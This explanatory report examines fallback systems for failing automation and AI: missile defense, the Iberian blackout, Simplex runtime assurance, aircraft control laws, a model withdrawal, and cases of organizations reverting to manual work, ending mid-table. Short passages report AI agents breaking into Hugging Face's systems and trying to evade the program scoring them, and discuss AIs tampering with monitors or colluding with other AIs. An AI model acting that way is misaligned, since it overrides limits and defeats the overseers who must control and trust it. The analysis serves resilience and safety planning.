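Many navies use the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, as a warship's last defense against missiles. It is effective out to roughly 1.5 kilometers. A missile flying at 300 meters per second covers that distance in five seconds, and one flying at 900 meters per second takes less than two. In automatic mode the gun therefore finds, tracks and fires at targets without waiting for an order. The crew decides when to switch that mode on and what counts as a threat.

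Land-based missile defense usually gives people a little longer. The American Patriot system has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile homing in on its radar. The crew fired and killed both airmen. On April 2, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, the second crew was told to ready its launchers and did not mean to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and launched.

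The engineer Mary Cummings wrote in 2006 that Patriot operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's choice, and that their displays were confusing and often wrong. A veto is useful only if the operator can use those ten seconds to get information the computer lacks, such as whether a friendly aircraft is due on the target's route. An operator who has only the computer's label to go on will usually accept it, especially if the target is labelled as a missile heading for the crew.

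The argument for automatic fire is that hesitating can also be fatal. A Pentagon advisory panel that reviewed the Patriot system in 2005 accepted that a largely automatic protocol would be needed against a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq, Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles in a month when allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had misclassified one in 10,000 of those sorties as a missile, it would have produced about four false targets, compared with nine real ones.

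Commanders had days to consider those numbers. They could have kept the batteries in a more cautious mode when few missiles were expected, accepting some extra risk to the crews. At this speed, the choice of mode and limits matters much more than the veto.

### The Iberian blackout

On April 28, 2025, Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity in well under two minutes and needed more than fifteen hours to restore it fully. The final investigation by a panel of 49 European experts found several causes, but the central problem was voltage. Many generators were helping to keep it down by absorbing reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that does no useful work but affects the voltage. When the voltage rose too high, protective devices disconnected some of those generators. Losing them pushed the voltage higher still, which caused more generators to disconnect.

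ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation of the findings by the association of European grid operators, gives the main steps:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts (MW) of generation lost near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW lost in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW lost across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
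| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are disconnected |

Only 24 seconds passed between the first of these events and the last. Voltages had begun to climb at 12:32:00, so even an operator who spotted the trend immediately had less than a minute and a half. Spain had shunt reactors that could have absorbed more reactive power, but about 42% of their capacity was disconnected, and operators did not have time to switch it on by hand. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, operators had disconnected some of the reactors only minutes before, to deal with low voltage during an earlier disturbance.

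The panel recommended controlling the reactors automatically. But the grid already had an automatic emergency plan, which worked as designed and still failed to stop the collapse. Its designers had planned mainly for a shortage of generation, where cutting off customers helps, but cutting off customers does not fix high voltage. Some generators also had automatic protection set to disconnect them earlier than the rules allowed. Replacing people with fast machines works only for failures that someone anticipated and set the machines up to handle.

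People had far more time to restore the grid, which took roughly 2,300 times as long as the 24-second collapse. Work began at 12:44, when hydroelectric plants started up without outside power, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Blackout in Spain, Portugal started with 2,200 MW power production loss*. Engineers built up small powered areas around these plants, joined them together and brought in electricity from France and Morocco. Attempts in several regions failed, and crews had to reconnect those regions from their neighbors. Portugal's transmission grid was back at 00:22 and Spain's at about 04:00.

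Automatic equipment did much of the physical work during those hours, but people chose the order of reconnection and changed the plan when an attempt failed. Broken telephone systems at some power companies and plants that would not start also delayed them. Power Magazine reports that the panel wants key operators to have communications that keep working for 24 hours in a blackout, as well as realistic restart tests and joint training at least every three years.

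If an AI system ran this grid, keeping thousands of people ready to correct the voltage by hand would be pointless. A much smaller group who could restart the grid without the AI would be very valuable, because restarting it is slow enough for people to manage.

### Which work has to be fast

Some work is fast because of physics, and some only because rivals are fast. One way to tell the two kinds apart is to imagine a rule that slows everyone down equally and ask whether the work would still serve its purpose.

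| Work | If everyone had to slow down | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Share trading | Investors could still buy and sell | Mostly rivals |
| Ad auctions | Sites could sell the space in advance | Rivals and impatient readers |
| Card payments | Customers would wait longer at the till | Convenience |
| Voltage control | Equipment would disconnect or break | Physics |
| Missile defense | The missile would arrive first | Physics, once it is launched |

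Trading is the clearest example of fast work that a rule can slow down. After the Flash Crash, Compliance Week reported on proposals to pause trading in a stock whose price moved 10% or more within five minutes. Regulators later adopted market-wide limits of this kind, which prevent orders from moving to another venue, as happened with Accenture's stock. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the E-Mini's five-second pause had worked but might be too short after a major news event.

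Pauses can also backfire. In January 2016 China began halting trading for 15 minutes if a leading share index moved 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. On the fourth trading day the market hit both limits within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the system that night. One likely reason is that investors rushed to sell before the next halt locked them in. The episode is a good argument against badly chosen limits, but it doesn't show that markets need to run in microseconds.

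An exchange could slow trading to a human pace by holding, say, one auction an hour. A trader could then think about each order, but a firm that handled thousands of stocks would still need enough traders to cover them. Most rules slow trading much less. The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second, which removes some of the advantage of having the fastest computer but is too short to help a human trader.

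Even where physics sets the pace, designers can often lengthen the time before a failure does damage. Spain allowed its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts, but some generators had to stay connected only up to that voltage. Most of Europe sets the limit at 420 kilovolts. A lower limit in Spain would have left more room for the voltage to rise before generators disconnected, and perhaps more time to respond.

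Cyber defense is harder to classify. Attackers are rivals, but a speed limit won't bind someone who is already breaking the law, so defenders have to match their pace in some tasks. They can still slow activity on their own networks. If a hospital limits each account to copying 1,000 patient records a minute, a thief with a stolen password needs almost a week to copy ten million. Software can isolate an infected computer at once, while staff take the next hour to decide whether to disconnect a whole ward. Perez notes that security staff and AI agents at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, worked together to stop the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents. The hospital's cap would sometimes delay a doctor or researcher with a good reason to copy more, so someone would need the authority to approve exceptions.

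## Falling back to older or simpler machines instead of people

When an AI system fails, another machine can take over its work. The insurer could go back to last year's software, which settled claims at a scale no claims office could match. Its card system has a fifth of a second for each purchase, so the only possible fallback is another machine. Engineers have built such fallbacks for decades, and they usually make the second machine simpler than the first so that people can test it thoroughly enough to trust it.

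### A simple controller behind a complex one

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that is too complicated to prove correct, and a slow one, Bubble Sort, that is simple enough. They run the fast program first, with a time limit. It can rearrange the items in a list but cannot add, delete or change any, and a small checker then tests whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, whatever errors the fast program contains.

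The Simplex architecture, which Sha originated, applies this idea to machines that control something physical. It has four parts:

- **High-performance controller:** runs the machine in normal conditions, and can be an AI system that nobody fully understands.
- **Safe controller:** performs less well, but engineers have verified that it keeps the machine out of danger.
- **Monitor:** tracks the state of the machine and the commands that the high-performance controller proposes.
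- **Switching rule:** determines when the safe controller takes over, and when the high-performance controller gets the machine back.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses this arrangement to combine traditional controllers with ones that learn by trial and error. The learned controller resumes control once the machine is safe and stable again.

A sorted list is easy to check, but there is often no way to tell whether a particular steering command is correct. The monitor therefore checks whether the machine would still be within safe limits after carrying out the command. Under Sha's rule, it rejects any command that might make the machine unstable and allows the rest without knowing whether they are correct. Similarly, checking whether the insurer's AI decided a claim correctly may take as much work as deciding the claim, but the insurer can easily check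 whether the day's payments are still below an amount it could afford to lose.

### Why the switch has to come early

It can be too late to save a machine before anything has visibly gone wrong. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but it can't stop in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *admissible* if it breaks no safety limit, and *recoverable* if the safe controller can keep the machine within those limits from then on. The car's state is admissible but not recoverable.

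Suppose an AI is driving toward a wall at 30 meters per second (108 km/h), and the safe controller can do nothing but brake, slowing the car by 6 meters per second every second. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate:

30² ÷ (2 × 6) = 75 meters

If the monitor checks the car every half-second and switches only when the wall is less than 75 meters away, it can easily switch too late. For example, if a check finds the car 80 meters away, the monitor leaves the AI in charge. By the next check the car has moved 15 meters, so the safe controller has only 65 meters to make a stop that needs 75. The car hits the wall at about 39 km/h.

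The switching rule therefore needs a margin for the distance the car covers between checks:

*switch if distance to the wall < stopping distance + speed × time between checks*

That puts the switch at 90 meters. If the AI might be accelerating by 3 meters per second every second, the switch has to come at about 98 meters. A larger margin is safer, but it makes the safe controller take over more often when nothing is wrong.

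Engineers also need to know the recovery limit accurately. On a wet road where the brakes slow the car by only 5 meters per second every second, the car needs 90 meters to stop, so switching at 90 meters leaves no room for delay. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that a safe switching rule depends on how well engineers have described the states from which the safe controller can recover.

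A system of this kind saved an F-16 pilot in May 2016. The student pilot passed out over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, called three times for the student to recover. The automatic system then leveled the wings and pulled the jet out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues count the system as the same type of design, with a person as the main controller. The roles were reversed on the Comair flight that crashed near Detroit in 1997, when the autopilot handed control to the pilots too late for them to save the plane.

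Slower services have recovery limits too. If a hospital's old software needs four hours to load current patient records, and the wards can manage safely for three hours without software, staff have to start loading the records at least an hour before they stop the AI. They won't have that hour in an emergency, so the hospital would need to keep the records in the old software current all the time.

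### Backups in aircraft, spacecraft and reactors

Airbus airliners from the A320 onward have several levels of flight control, which pilots call laws. In normal law, computers interpret the pilot's movements of a sidestick and prevent dangerous maneuvers. An A320 will not bank beyond 67 degrees, for example, however far the pilot pushes the stick. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws*, failures of computers, sensors, hydraulics or engines can drop the aircraft to alternate law, which has fewer protections, or to direct law, in which the control surfaces follow the stick. Because the stick has no mechanical connection to those surfaces, even direct law needs working electronics. The last resort is a mechanical backup, which lets the crew keep the plane flying with the rudder pedals and a trim wheel during a temporary loss of electrical power.

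Each step down to a simpler flight-control mode leaves more to the pilots. On June 1, 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected and the Airbus A330 dropped from normal to alternate law, so it no longer had the protection that would have stopped the pilots from stalling it. They stalled it, and all 228 people aboard died. The plane could still fly after the change, but the pilots may not have understood what losing the protection meant, according to FlightGlobal's report on the official investigation.

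Pilots can fly an Airbus in direct law because the aircraft is naturally stable. If a gust pushes the nose up, the tail tends to bring it back down. Designers make some fighters unstable to help them turn quickly. If a gust lifts the nose of an unstable aircraft, the airflow pushes it up further. If the error doubles every fifth of a second, one degree becomes 32 degrees within a second, and a pilot who needs half a second to respond is correcting an error that has already grown almost sixfold. A control stick connected directly to the surfaces would therefore be useless. On NASA's X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, computers adjusted the surfaces up to 40 times a second. If the digital computers failed, simpler analog ones took over, because a human pilot could not react fast enough.

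The X-29 is a good model for work at machine tempo because its designers accepted that a person could not be the backup. The simple backup can also be an older machine. The Boeing 777's normal flight software is new and complex, but its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been flying for over 25 years when Sha described the design. Sha notes that the 777 should always stay within limits from which the 747 laws could take over.

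Four of the Space Shuttle's five main computers ran the same program and checked one another, which protected the crew if a computer broke but not if the program was wrong. Because the designers were worried about software errors, the fifth computer ran a smaller program, written by a different contractor, that could get the crew to orbit or back to the ground. An astronaut had to press a button to engage it. No crew needed to in 135 missions, so it never had a full test in flight. The fifth computer delayed the first launch in April 1981, when a timing error kept it from synchronizing with the other four.

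Nuclear plants have backups that work on different physical principles. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983, an automatic signal should have shut down a reactor by opening either of two circuit breakers. Both stuck because the same kind of part had failed in each, and operators shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. US regulators responded with a rule requiring extra protective equipment that works differently from the main shutdown system. Britain's Sizewell B has two automatic protection systems, one that runs on software and one that uses magnetic circuits with no software, so a programming error cannot disable both.

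### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a US government order forced Anthropic's customers to fall back from its newest AI models to older ones. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would disable both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

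Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, a blog post about Anthropic's announcement, recorded the cutoff with a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script got its last reply shortly before 9:59 p.m. Eastern time, then an error message recommending an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Customers therefore had less than five hours between the order and the cutoff, but Anthropic's other models were not affected.

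On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, more than 18 days after the cutoff, first on Anthropic's own services and then on those of cloud companies. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new safety filter that blocked, in over 99% of cases, the technique that had worried the government. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

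There seem to be no published figures on how much work customers lost or how well they managed with Opus 4.8. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argued in *Who pulls the plug* (2026) that firms relying on Fable 5 without an alternative had taken a real risk, but it did not measure any losses. The episode does not prove that falling back to an older model is easy, because Fable 5 was only three days old and customers had been working without it earlier that same week. A company that had spent two years building its work around one model would probably have had much more trouble.

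The episode also shows that an older model can have the same fault that made people withdraw the new one. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities, and in one case to write code that exploited one. Anthropic repeated this with other models, including Opus 4.8 and models from two other companies, and all of them could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in showing that Fable 5 was no more dangerous than its rivals. But if its tests were right, customers moved to a model that could also do what the government objected to.

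A graduated response under H.R. 9917, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, could move an operation to a backup system or to an earlier version of the AI. These protect against different failures, because an earlier version will usually come from the same supplier and may run in the same data centers, while a backup system can use a different supplier and different data centers.

### When the fallback fails too

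A common-mode failure is one where a single cause disables both a system and its backup. Even a small chance of one makes it much more likely that both will fail together. Suppose the insurer's AI and its fallback each fail on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on one day in a million. If 5% of the failures have a cause that affects both, they fail together on about one day in 20,000, which is 50 times as often.

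Having different people write the backup helps less than one might expect. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write a program to the same specification. In a million tests, the programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance, partly because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. AI models may be more alike than those programs were, since companies train them on much of the same text with similar methods. Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that, on one set of tests, when two language models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

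A fallback can also share equipment with the system it replaces. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a Simplex design loses its guarantee if an operating-system fault crashes the safe controller or the monitor. Sha's remedy is to put the safe controller on separate hardware, so that faults in the complex software can't reach it. Britain's air traffic service had a related problem in 2023, when its backup flight-planning system failed in the same way as the primary.

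On September 3, 2026, the three best-known American AI services failed at overlapping times. The companies' own statements and status pages give these details:

| Service | Trouble began (UTC) | Trouble ended (UTC) | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | about 13:23 | 16:16 | "Infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | about 17:07 | Outage at a Memphis data center |
| ChatGPT | about 14:43 | about 15:17, then a further period of errors | Routing error |

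The times for ChatGPT come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). All three services had problems for at least 34 minutes, although many users could still get through. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found that Google had not acknowledged a problem with Gemini and that Google's status history showed none. Some news reports had included Gemini because users had complained about it.

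Nobody has established a common cause, but the likeliest link is between Claude and Grok. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, apologized to "compute partners" affected by the Memphis outage. Its parent company, SpaceX, rents a Memphis data center, Colossus 1, to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). But SpaceXAI did not name the partners, and Anthropic did not say whose infrastructure had failed.

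Chance could occasionally produce such an overlap. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives 90-day uptimes of 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's website, or about 8 and 13 hours of downtime. If the outages were independent, both services would be down together for about three minutes every 90 days on average. It would take about three years to accumulate 34 minutes of overlap by chance. That makes a link between the outages somewhat more likely but doesn't prove one, especially since outages tend to come in long blocks and both services are busy at the same hours. Customers who lose one service may also rush to another and overload it, so a fallback that works for one company could fail if thousands of companies chose the same one.

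The outage also affected older Claude models that people might have planned to use as a fallback. IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's incident log, lists Opus 4.8 and the even older Opus 4.6 among the models that failed. At 15:25 most of the models had recovered, but Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had recommended in June, still had problems.

### Keeping an old system usable

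Old systems decay unless someone uses them. Data formats change, the staff who understood the software leave, and suppliers retire models. In 2012, Knight Capital's staff made the firm's losses worse by going back to old code that nobody had retested in years. People also get out of practice with fallbacks. A contributor to *Airbus Flight control laws*, a discussion on a pilots' forum, wrote that crews have landed with the mechanical backup, according to Airbus, but that pilots do not train for it.

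The best remedy is probably to give the old system some real work every day. Anthropic does this as a side effect of its safety filter, which sends blocked Fable 5 requests to Opus 4.8. The insurer could send 1% of its claims, or 10,000 a day, to last year's software and compare the results with the AI's. That would reveal most changes in data or rules, but not whether the old software could handle all million claims a day. To test that, the insurer would need to run it at full load occasionally and pay for enough computers to do so.

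### When people distrust all advanced AI

An older AI may keep the service running but leave the insurer just as dependent on AI. Suppose last year's software is itself an AI that settles 600,000 claims a day, the work of 30,000 adjusters. The 400 people in the claims office could neither replace it nor check more than a small fraction of its decisions. This matters little if the insurer switched off the newest model because of a bug, but a great deal if the insurer no longer trusts AI systems to follow instructions.

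A Simplex design also assumes that the complex part cannot tamper with the simple part or the monitor. That is reasonable for flight software, which has no plans of its own, but it may not hold for capable AI agents. According to Perez, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 had also tried to evade the automated program scoring them. An older AI is not an independent backup if it might cooperate with the newer one or behave the same way.

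Whether a fallback works therefore depends on why the main system stopped:

| Reason the AI stopped | Older model from the same supplier | Another supplier's model | Ordinary software |
|---|---|---|---|
| New bug in the latest model | Works | Works | Works |
| Government withdraws one model | Works | Works | Works |
| Supplier's whole service fails | Fails | Usually works | Works |
| Data center fails | Works only if it runs elsewhere | Works only if it runs elsewhere | Works only if it runs elsewhere |
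| People distrust all advanced AI | Fails | Fails | Works |

Ordinary software is the only fallback here that would still be usable if people stopped trusting AI in general, but it can do only the work that people know how to write down as rules. If 70% of the insurer's claims were under $200, software that paid those and held the rest would settle 700,000 a day. If 5% of those were invalid and averaged $100 each, the insurer would lose $3.5 million a day, which a large company might accept for a few weeks. Its 400 people would still have 300,000 larger claims to sort through every day. A hospital that had stopped trusting its AI would be worse off, because nobody has a rule that simple for reading a scan.

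## What happened when organizations had to work by hand

Several large organizations have suddenly lost the systems they depended on and had to work by hand. Most lost ordinary software to a bug or a cyberattack, and none of the cases below began with an AI failure. They are still some of the best evidence of how much work people can take back at short notice, because real customers were waiting and someone usually counted how much work got done.

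The cases can be compared by how much of the normal volume people handled, how quickly they started working by hand, how long they had to continue, whether anyone came to harm, and who paid.

### One flight plan, two failed systems

On August 28, 2023, a public holiday and one of the busiest travel days of the year, the system that processes flight plans failed at NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company. Controllers use these plans to know which aircraft are coming and by what route. The Civil Aviation Authority, which regulates aviation, appointed the panel that wrote the fullest account, *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

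The trouble began at 8:32 a.m. with the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The system had to find the point where the plane would leave British airspace. It rejected two candidates because they were not in the plan the airline had filed, then tried a third, Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The filed plan did contain a DVL, but it was Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The system therefore calculated that the plane would leave British airspace long before entering it. Because this was impossible, the system shut itself down to avoid sending bad data to controllers. The backup took over, ran the same software on the same plan and also shut down, all within about 20 seconds of the plan's arrival.

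Staff immediately began entering flight data by hand. The automatic system typically processed 800 plans an hour at busy times, while staff could enter about 60, or 7.5% as many. The control center at Swanwick, in southern England, had only seven terminals for this work, because staff normally used them to correct the few plans the computer rejected. NATS's other center, in Scotland, also had terminals, but nobody there had been trained to enter a full plan.

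Staff used most of that small capacity to update plans for aircraft already flying, ahead of new flights. Controllers still had up to four hours of processed plans in storage, but these went out of date whenever an aircraft changed its speed, height or route. NATS limited departures to match what staff could handle, accepting 360 flights an hour from 11:00, 60 from about 12:30 and 30 from 13:00. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, and the last restrictions ended at 18:03.

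Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result, which the panel called a significant achievement. NATS estimates that about 75% of planned flights operated, far more than the 7.5% of flight plans that staff could enter by hand. The stored plans covered much of the morning, and the tightest limits lasted less than three hours.

The failure still affected more than 700,000 people. About 300,000 had their flights canceled, 95,000 waited more than three hours and at least another 300,000 had shorter delays. Some did not get home until the end of the week. The panel put the total cost at £75–100 million, of which airlines bore about £65 million. Passengers were not entitled to fixed compensation, because the regulator considered the failure an extraordinary circumstance, and some waited months for airlines to reimburse them for hotels and meals.

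### Ninety-three terminals

NATS could have had a much larger manual service. If seven terminals handle 60 plans an hour, each handles about 8.6, or one every seven minutes. To keep up with the usual 800, NATS would have needed:

800 ÷ 8.6 = about 93 staffed terminals

That is 86 more than it had, a small gap for a national service. By comparison, the same kind of staffing formula gave hundreds of thousands of operators when applied to telephone calls.

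NATS told the panel that about 200 extra staff, working around the clock for the busiest seven months of the year, could provide 80% of the automatic system's capacity for £10.75 million a year. That staffing estimate looks a little low. At seven minutes per flight plan, 80% of capacity would take 75 terminals, and keeping each one staffed day and night takes about five people, or about 375 in total. NATS may have assumed quieter nights or faster typing, but it could have employed 375 people if it needed them.

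Britain lacked a full manual fallback because NATS had chosen not to pay for one. NATS argued that so much typing would cause more errors and create an unacceptable safety risk. Airlines also change more flight plans when service is disrupted, so the work grows just when people have to do it by hand. The panel agreed that neither safety nor cost justified a manual service on this scale.

Employing the extra typists for seven to nine years would have cost about as much as the August 2023 failure. NATS had suffered another major outage less than nine years earlier, in December 2014, so the cost argument is closer than it looks. But typists would be useless in many other kinds of failure, and they could not have prevented all the losses in 2023. NATS would also have had to pay for them, at least at first, while airlines and passengers bore most of the cost of doing without them.

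NATS had much cheaper ways to shorten the outage. The faulty plan was stuck at the front of a queue, so every time engineers restarted the system, it received the same plan and shut down again. The engineer who could do a full restart was on call at home because of the holiday and took an hour and a half to arrive. NATS took more than four hours to contact the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, which then found the solution in about 30 minutes. If NATS had called three hours earlier, it might have restored the system by about 11:30, before the most severe limits began.

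In June 2024 NATS discovered that the 2018 version of the software would have set the faulty plan aside for a person and carried on with the rest. The manufacturer left out the check that made this possible when it rewrote the software in 2021, and NATS had not known the check existed. A backup running the 2018 version would probably have kept almost every flight on schedule while one person handled the faulty plan.

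### Aluminum and shipping containers

In the early hours of March 19, 2019, attackers hit the Norwegian aluminum company Norsk Hydro with ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. Hydro kept most of its business areas close to normal output, but only with labor-intensive workarounds and manual procedures.

The exception was Extruded Solutions, the division that presses aluminum into shapes for products such as window frames and car parts. Several of its plants stopped because they could not connect to their production systems, according to AlCircle's *Hydro updates on the status of recent cyber-attack*. On March 21 Hydro said the division was running at about 50% of normal capacity and also using stock to keep deliveries going. A week later Hydro reported 80–85% in three of the division's four units, but only 40–50% in the fourth, which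 makes building systems. By April 12 the division was at 85–90%, but Hydro still described "a lot of workarounds and local variations from plant to plant".

The divisions probably differed because their jobs need different amounts of information. A smelter makes large amounts of a few products. Workers at an extrusion plant have to know which shape, alloy and length each customer has ordered, and that information was in the computers. The BBC reported that retired workers came back to some plants to help run the lines the old way. They could help because the presses still worked and they remembered how to use them.

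Hydro had received no reports of safety incidents by March 25. It later estimated the cost at 550–650 million kroner (roughly $70 million) for the first half of the year, and it bore most of that itself.

In June 2017, malware called NotPetya wiped computers across the shipping company Maersk's network. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told the World Economic Forum the following January that staff had handled about 80% of normal volume by hand for ten days while the company reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. The 80% figure may be generous, since it is a round number from a chairman describing his own company's recovery. Some port terminals could not process trucks at all in the first days. Maersk put its losses at $250–300 million.

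Maersk's staff took bookings through personal email accounts, WhatsApp and spreadsheets, but they could not rebuild the network without a copy of the records that control who may use it. The malware had destroyed every copy except one. According to a 2018 account in Wired magazine, that copy survived because a power cut had taken Maersk's Ghana office offline before the malware reached it. The office's internet connection was too slow to send the data, so employees flew the drive to England.

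Ships could still sail and cranes could still lift containers, so Maersk's employees only had to do the paperwork by hand. Their customers also had good reason to help, since a company with goods at sea cannot easily switch to another carrier.

### Irish hospitals go back to paper

On May 14, 2021, Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive, shut down all its IT systems nationwide because of a ransomware attack. Doctors went back to pen and paper, according to a newspaper report reposted by BreachExchange (2021). The attack affected more than 80% of the organization's IT, and 31 of its 54 acute hospitals canceled services, including surgery and radiotherapy, according to the technology news site The Stack.

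Paper can replace computers for some hospital work, but not all of it. A doctor can write a prescription by hand, but a radiotherapy machine needs a computer to aim its beam. Paper also helps most in hospitals that never stopped using it. Most Irish hospitals still kept paper charts when their computers went down in 2021, so doctors could often look up a patient's history. Dublin's Rotunda maternity hospital had moved to electronic records, and on the first day of the outage it canceled most outpatient visits, except for women at least 36 weeks pregnant.

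The attackers released a decryption key within about a week, but the systems still took months to restore. According to the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), technicians, helped by the Defence Forces and others, had to load decryption software onto each device before anyone could use it. The health service had more than 70,000 devices at 4,000 locations and no documented plan for recovering from a ransomware attack on this scale. Full recovery took four months, according to HHS, the US health department.

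It is hard to say how many patients were harmed, because a canceled operation does not show up as an accident, and a patient whose cancer treatment starts a month late may be worse off years later. Hydro could make up for lost production by running its presses longer in April. The Irish hospitals could reschedule appointments, but they could not always undo the effects of the wait.

### The American ground stop

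Sometimes the safest response to a failure is to stop. At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on November 13, 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the United States "out of an abundance of caution" after a technical problem (FAA, *Nationwide Ground Stop*). The halt lasted about five hours (CBS News, *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026) and delayed more than 10,000 flights (Konkel, *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop*, 2026).

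The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, explained the cause to Congress on December 1. Technicians had tried and failed in October to install a new router on a flawed fiber-optic line in El Dorado, Arkansas. On November 13 a technician forced the installation through, which set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line and then across the network. The contractor, L3Harris, blamed the flood on an incompatibility between two types of router (Associated Press, *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router*, 2026). The FAA had introduced an AI tool for managing traffic only days earlier, but the transportation secretary said it was not to blame (Tangermann, *Transportation Secretary Unable to Explain Why Air Traffic Control Systems Were Updated*, 2026).

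The flood made radar and communications unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centers that direct high-altitude traffic, and it affected both primary and backup lines. Trained controllers were on duty. They can separate aircraft without radar by having pilots report their positions and keeping planes much farther apart, but that requires reliable radio contact. Extra controllers would have had the same faulty signals.

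Halting departures works well because it reduces the workload. Aircraft already in the air keep landing, so after a few hours there is hardly any traffic left to control. Aircraft on the ground are safe and can stay there for days if necessary. A hospital can also reduce its workload by turning away new patients, but those patients still need treatment.

### An accounting firm that forgot how to do the accounts

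In all of these cases the organization got its old system back. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied a firm that gave up an automatic system for good. The firm, which they call AccComp, has nearly 1,000 employees and does the accounts of other companies in Northern Europe. From 2008 it used specialized software to track its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, and to calculate how much value they lost each year.

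This work is difficult in AccComp's country because the figures for a company's own accounts can differ from those for its taxes, and someone has to track the difference from year to year. The software tracked it, filled in the tax forms and kept up with changes in the law. If the tax office had a question, the software often supplied an answer that an accountant could copy and paste. It also had a function that explained its calculations, but the accountants rarely used it. One recalled that they "didn't have to think about anything at all".

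In 2015 AccComp's managers replaced the software to simplify the company's IT. The new system could not handle fixed assets, so the accountants had to do the work in Excel. They seemed to manage until, some months later, the tax office and several clients began asking why the balance sheets did not match. Nobody had been recording the differences between the accounting and tax figures, because the old software had done it automatically and some of the accountants had not known it was necessary. AccComp had to bring in consultants from the software's supplier to correct the accounts.

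The company had tried to preserve its expertise by appointing one accountant to attend outside courses and teach the others, but one expert was not enough. The company never tested whether the others were learning, and one colleague admitted to tuning out during the training. The accountant disliked the decision to drop the software and left soon afterward.

The accountants then relearned the work by studying old client files, working backward from the software's calculations and taking courses that managers had now made compulsory. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving.

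The study draws on 25 interviews with 16 people, only a handful of whom had done this work both with and without the software. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues did not test anyone's skill before or after. Some of the accountants had joined around the time the software arrived, so they may never have learned the harder parts of the job. But the accounts did contain errors, and outsiders found them before the accountants did.

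This makes AccComp's failure more worrying than a sudden outage. NATS knew within seconds that it had a problem. AccComp kept producing reports, so a manager who measured only the volume of work would have thought the return to manual work had gone well. If the accountants had prepared one set of reports by hand while the old software was still running, they could have compared it with the software's version and found the missing step before any client did.

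### How the cases compare

| Case | Normal work kept | Start of manual work | Duration | Harm | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK flight plans | 7.5% of plans an hour; about 75% of flights | At once | 6 hours | No safety incidents reported | Mostly airlines and passengers |
| Hydro's extrusion plants | 50% after 2 days; 85–90% after 24 | Within days | Over 3 weeks | No safety incidents reported in the first week | Mostly Hydro |
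| Maersk | About 80%, by its chairman's estimate | Within days | 10 days | Mainly financial | Maersk and its customers |
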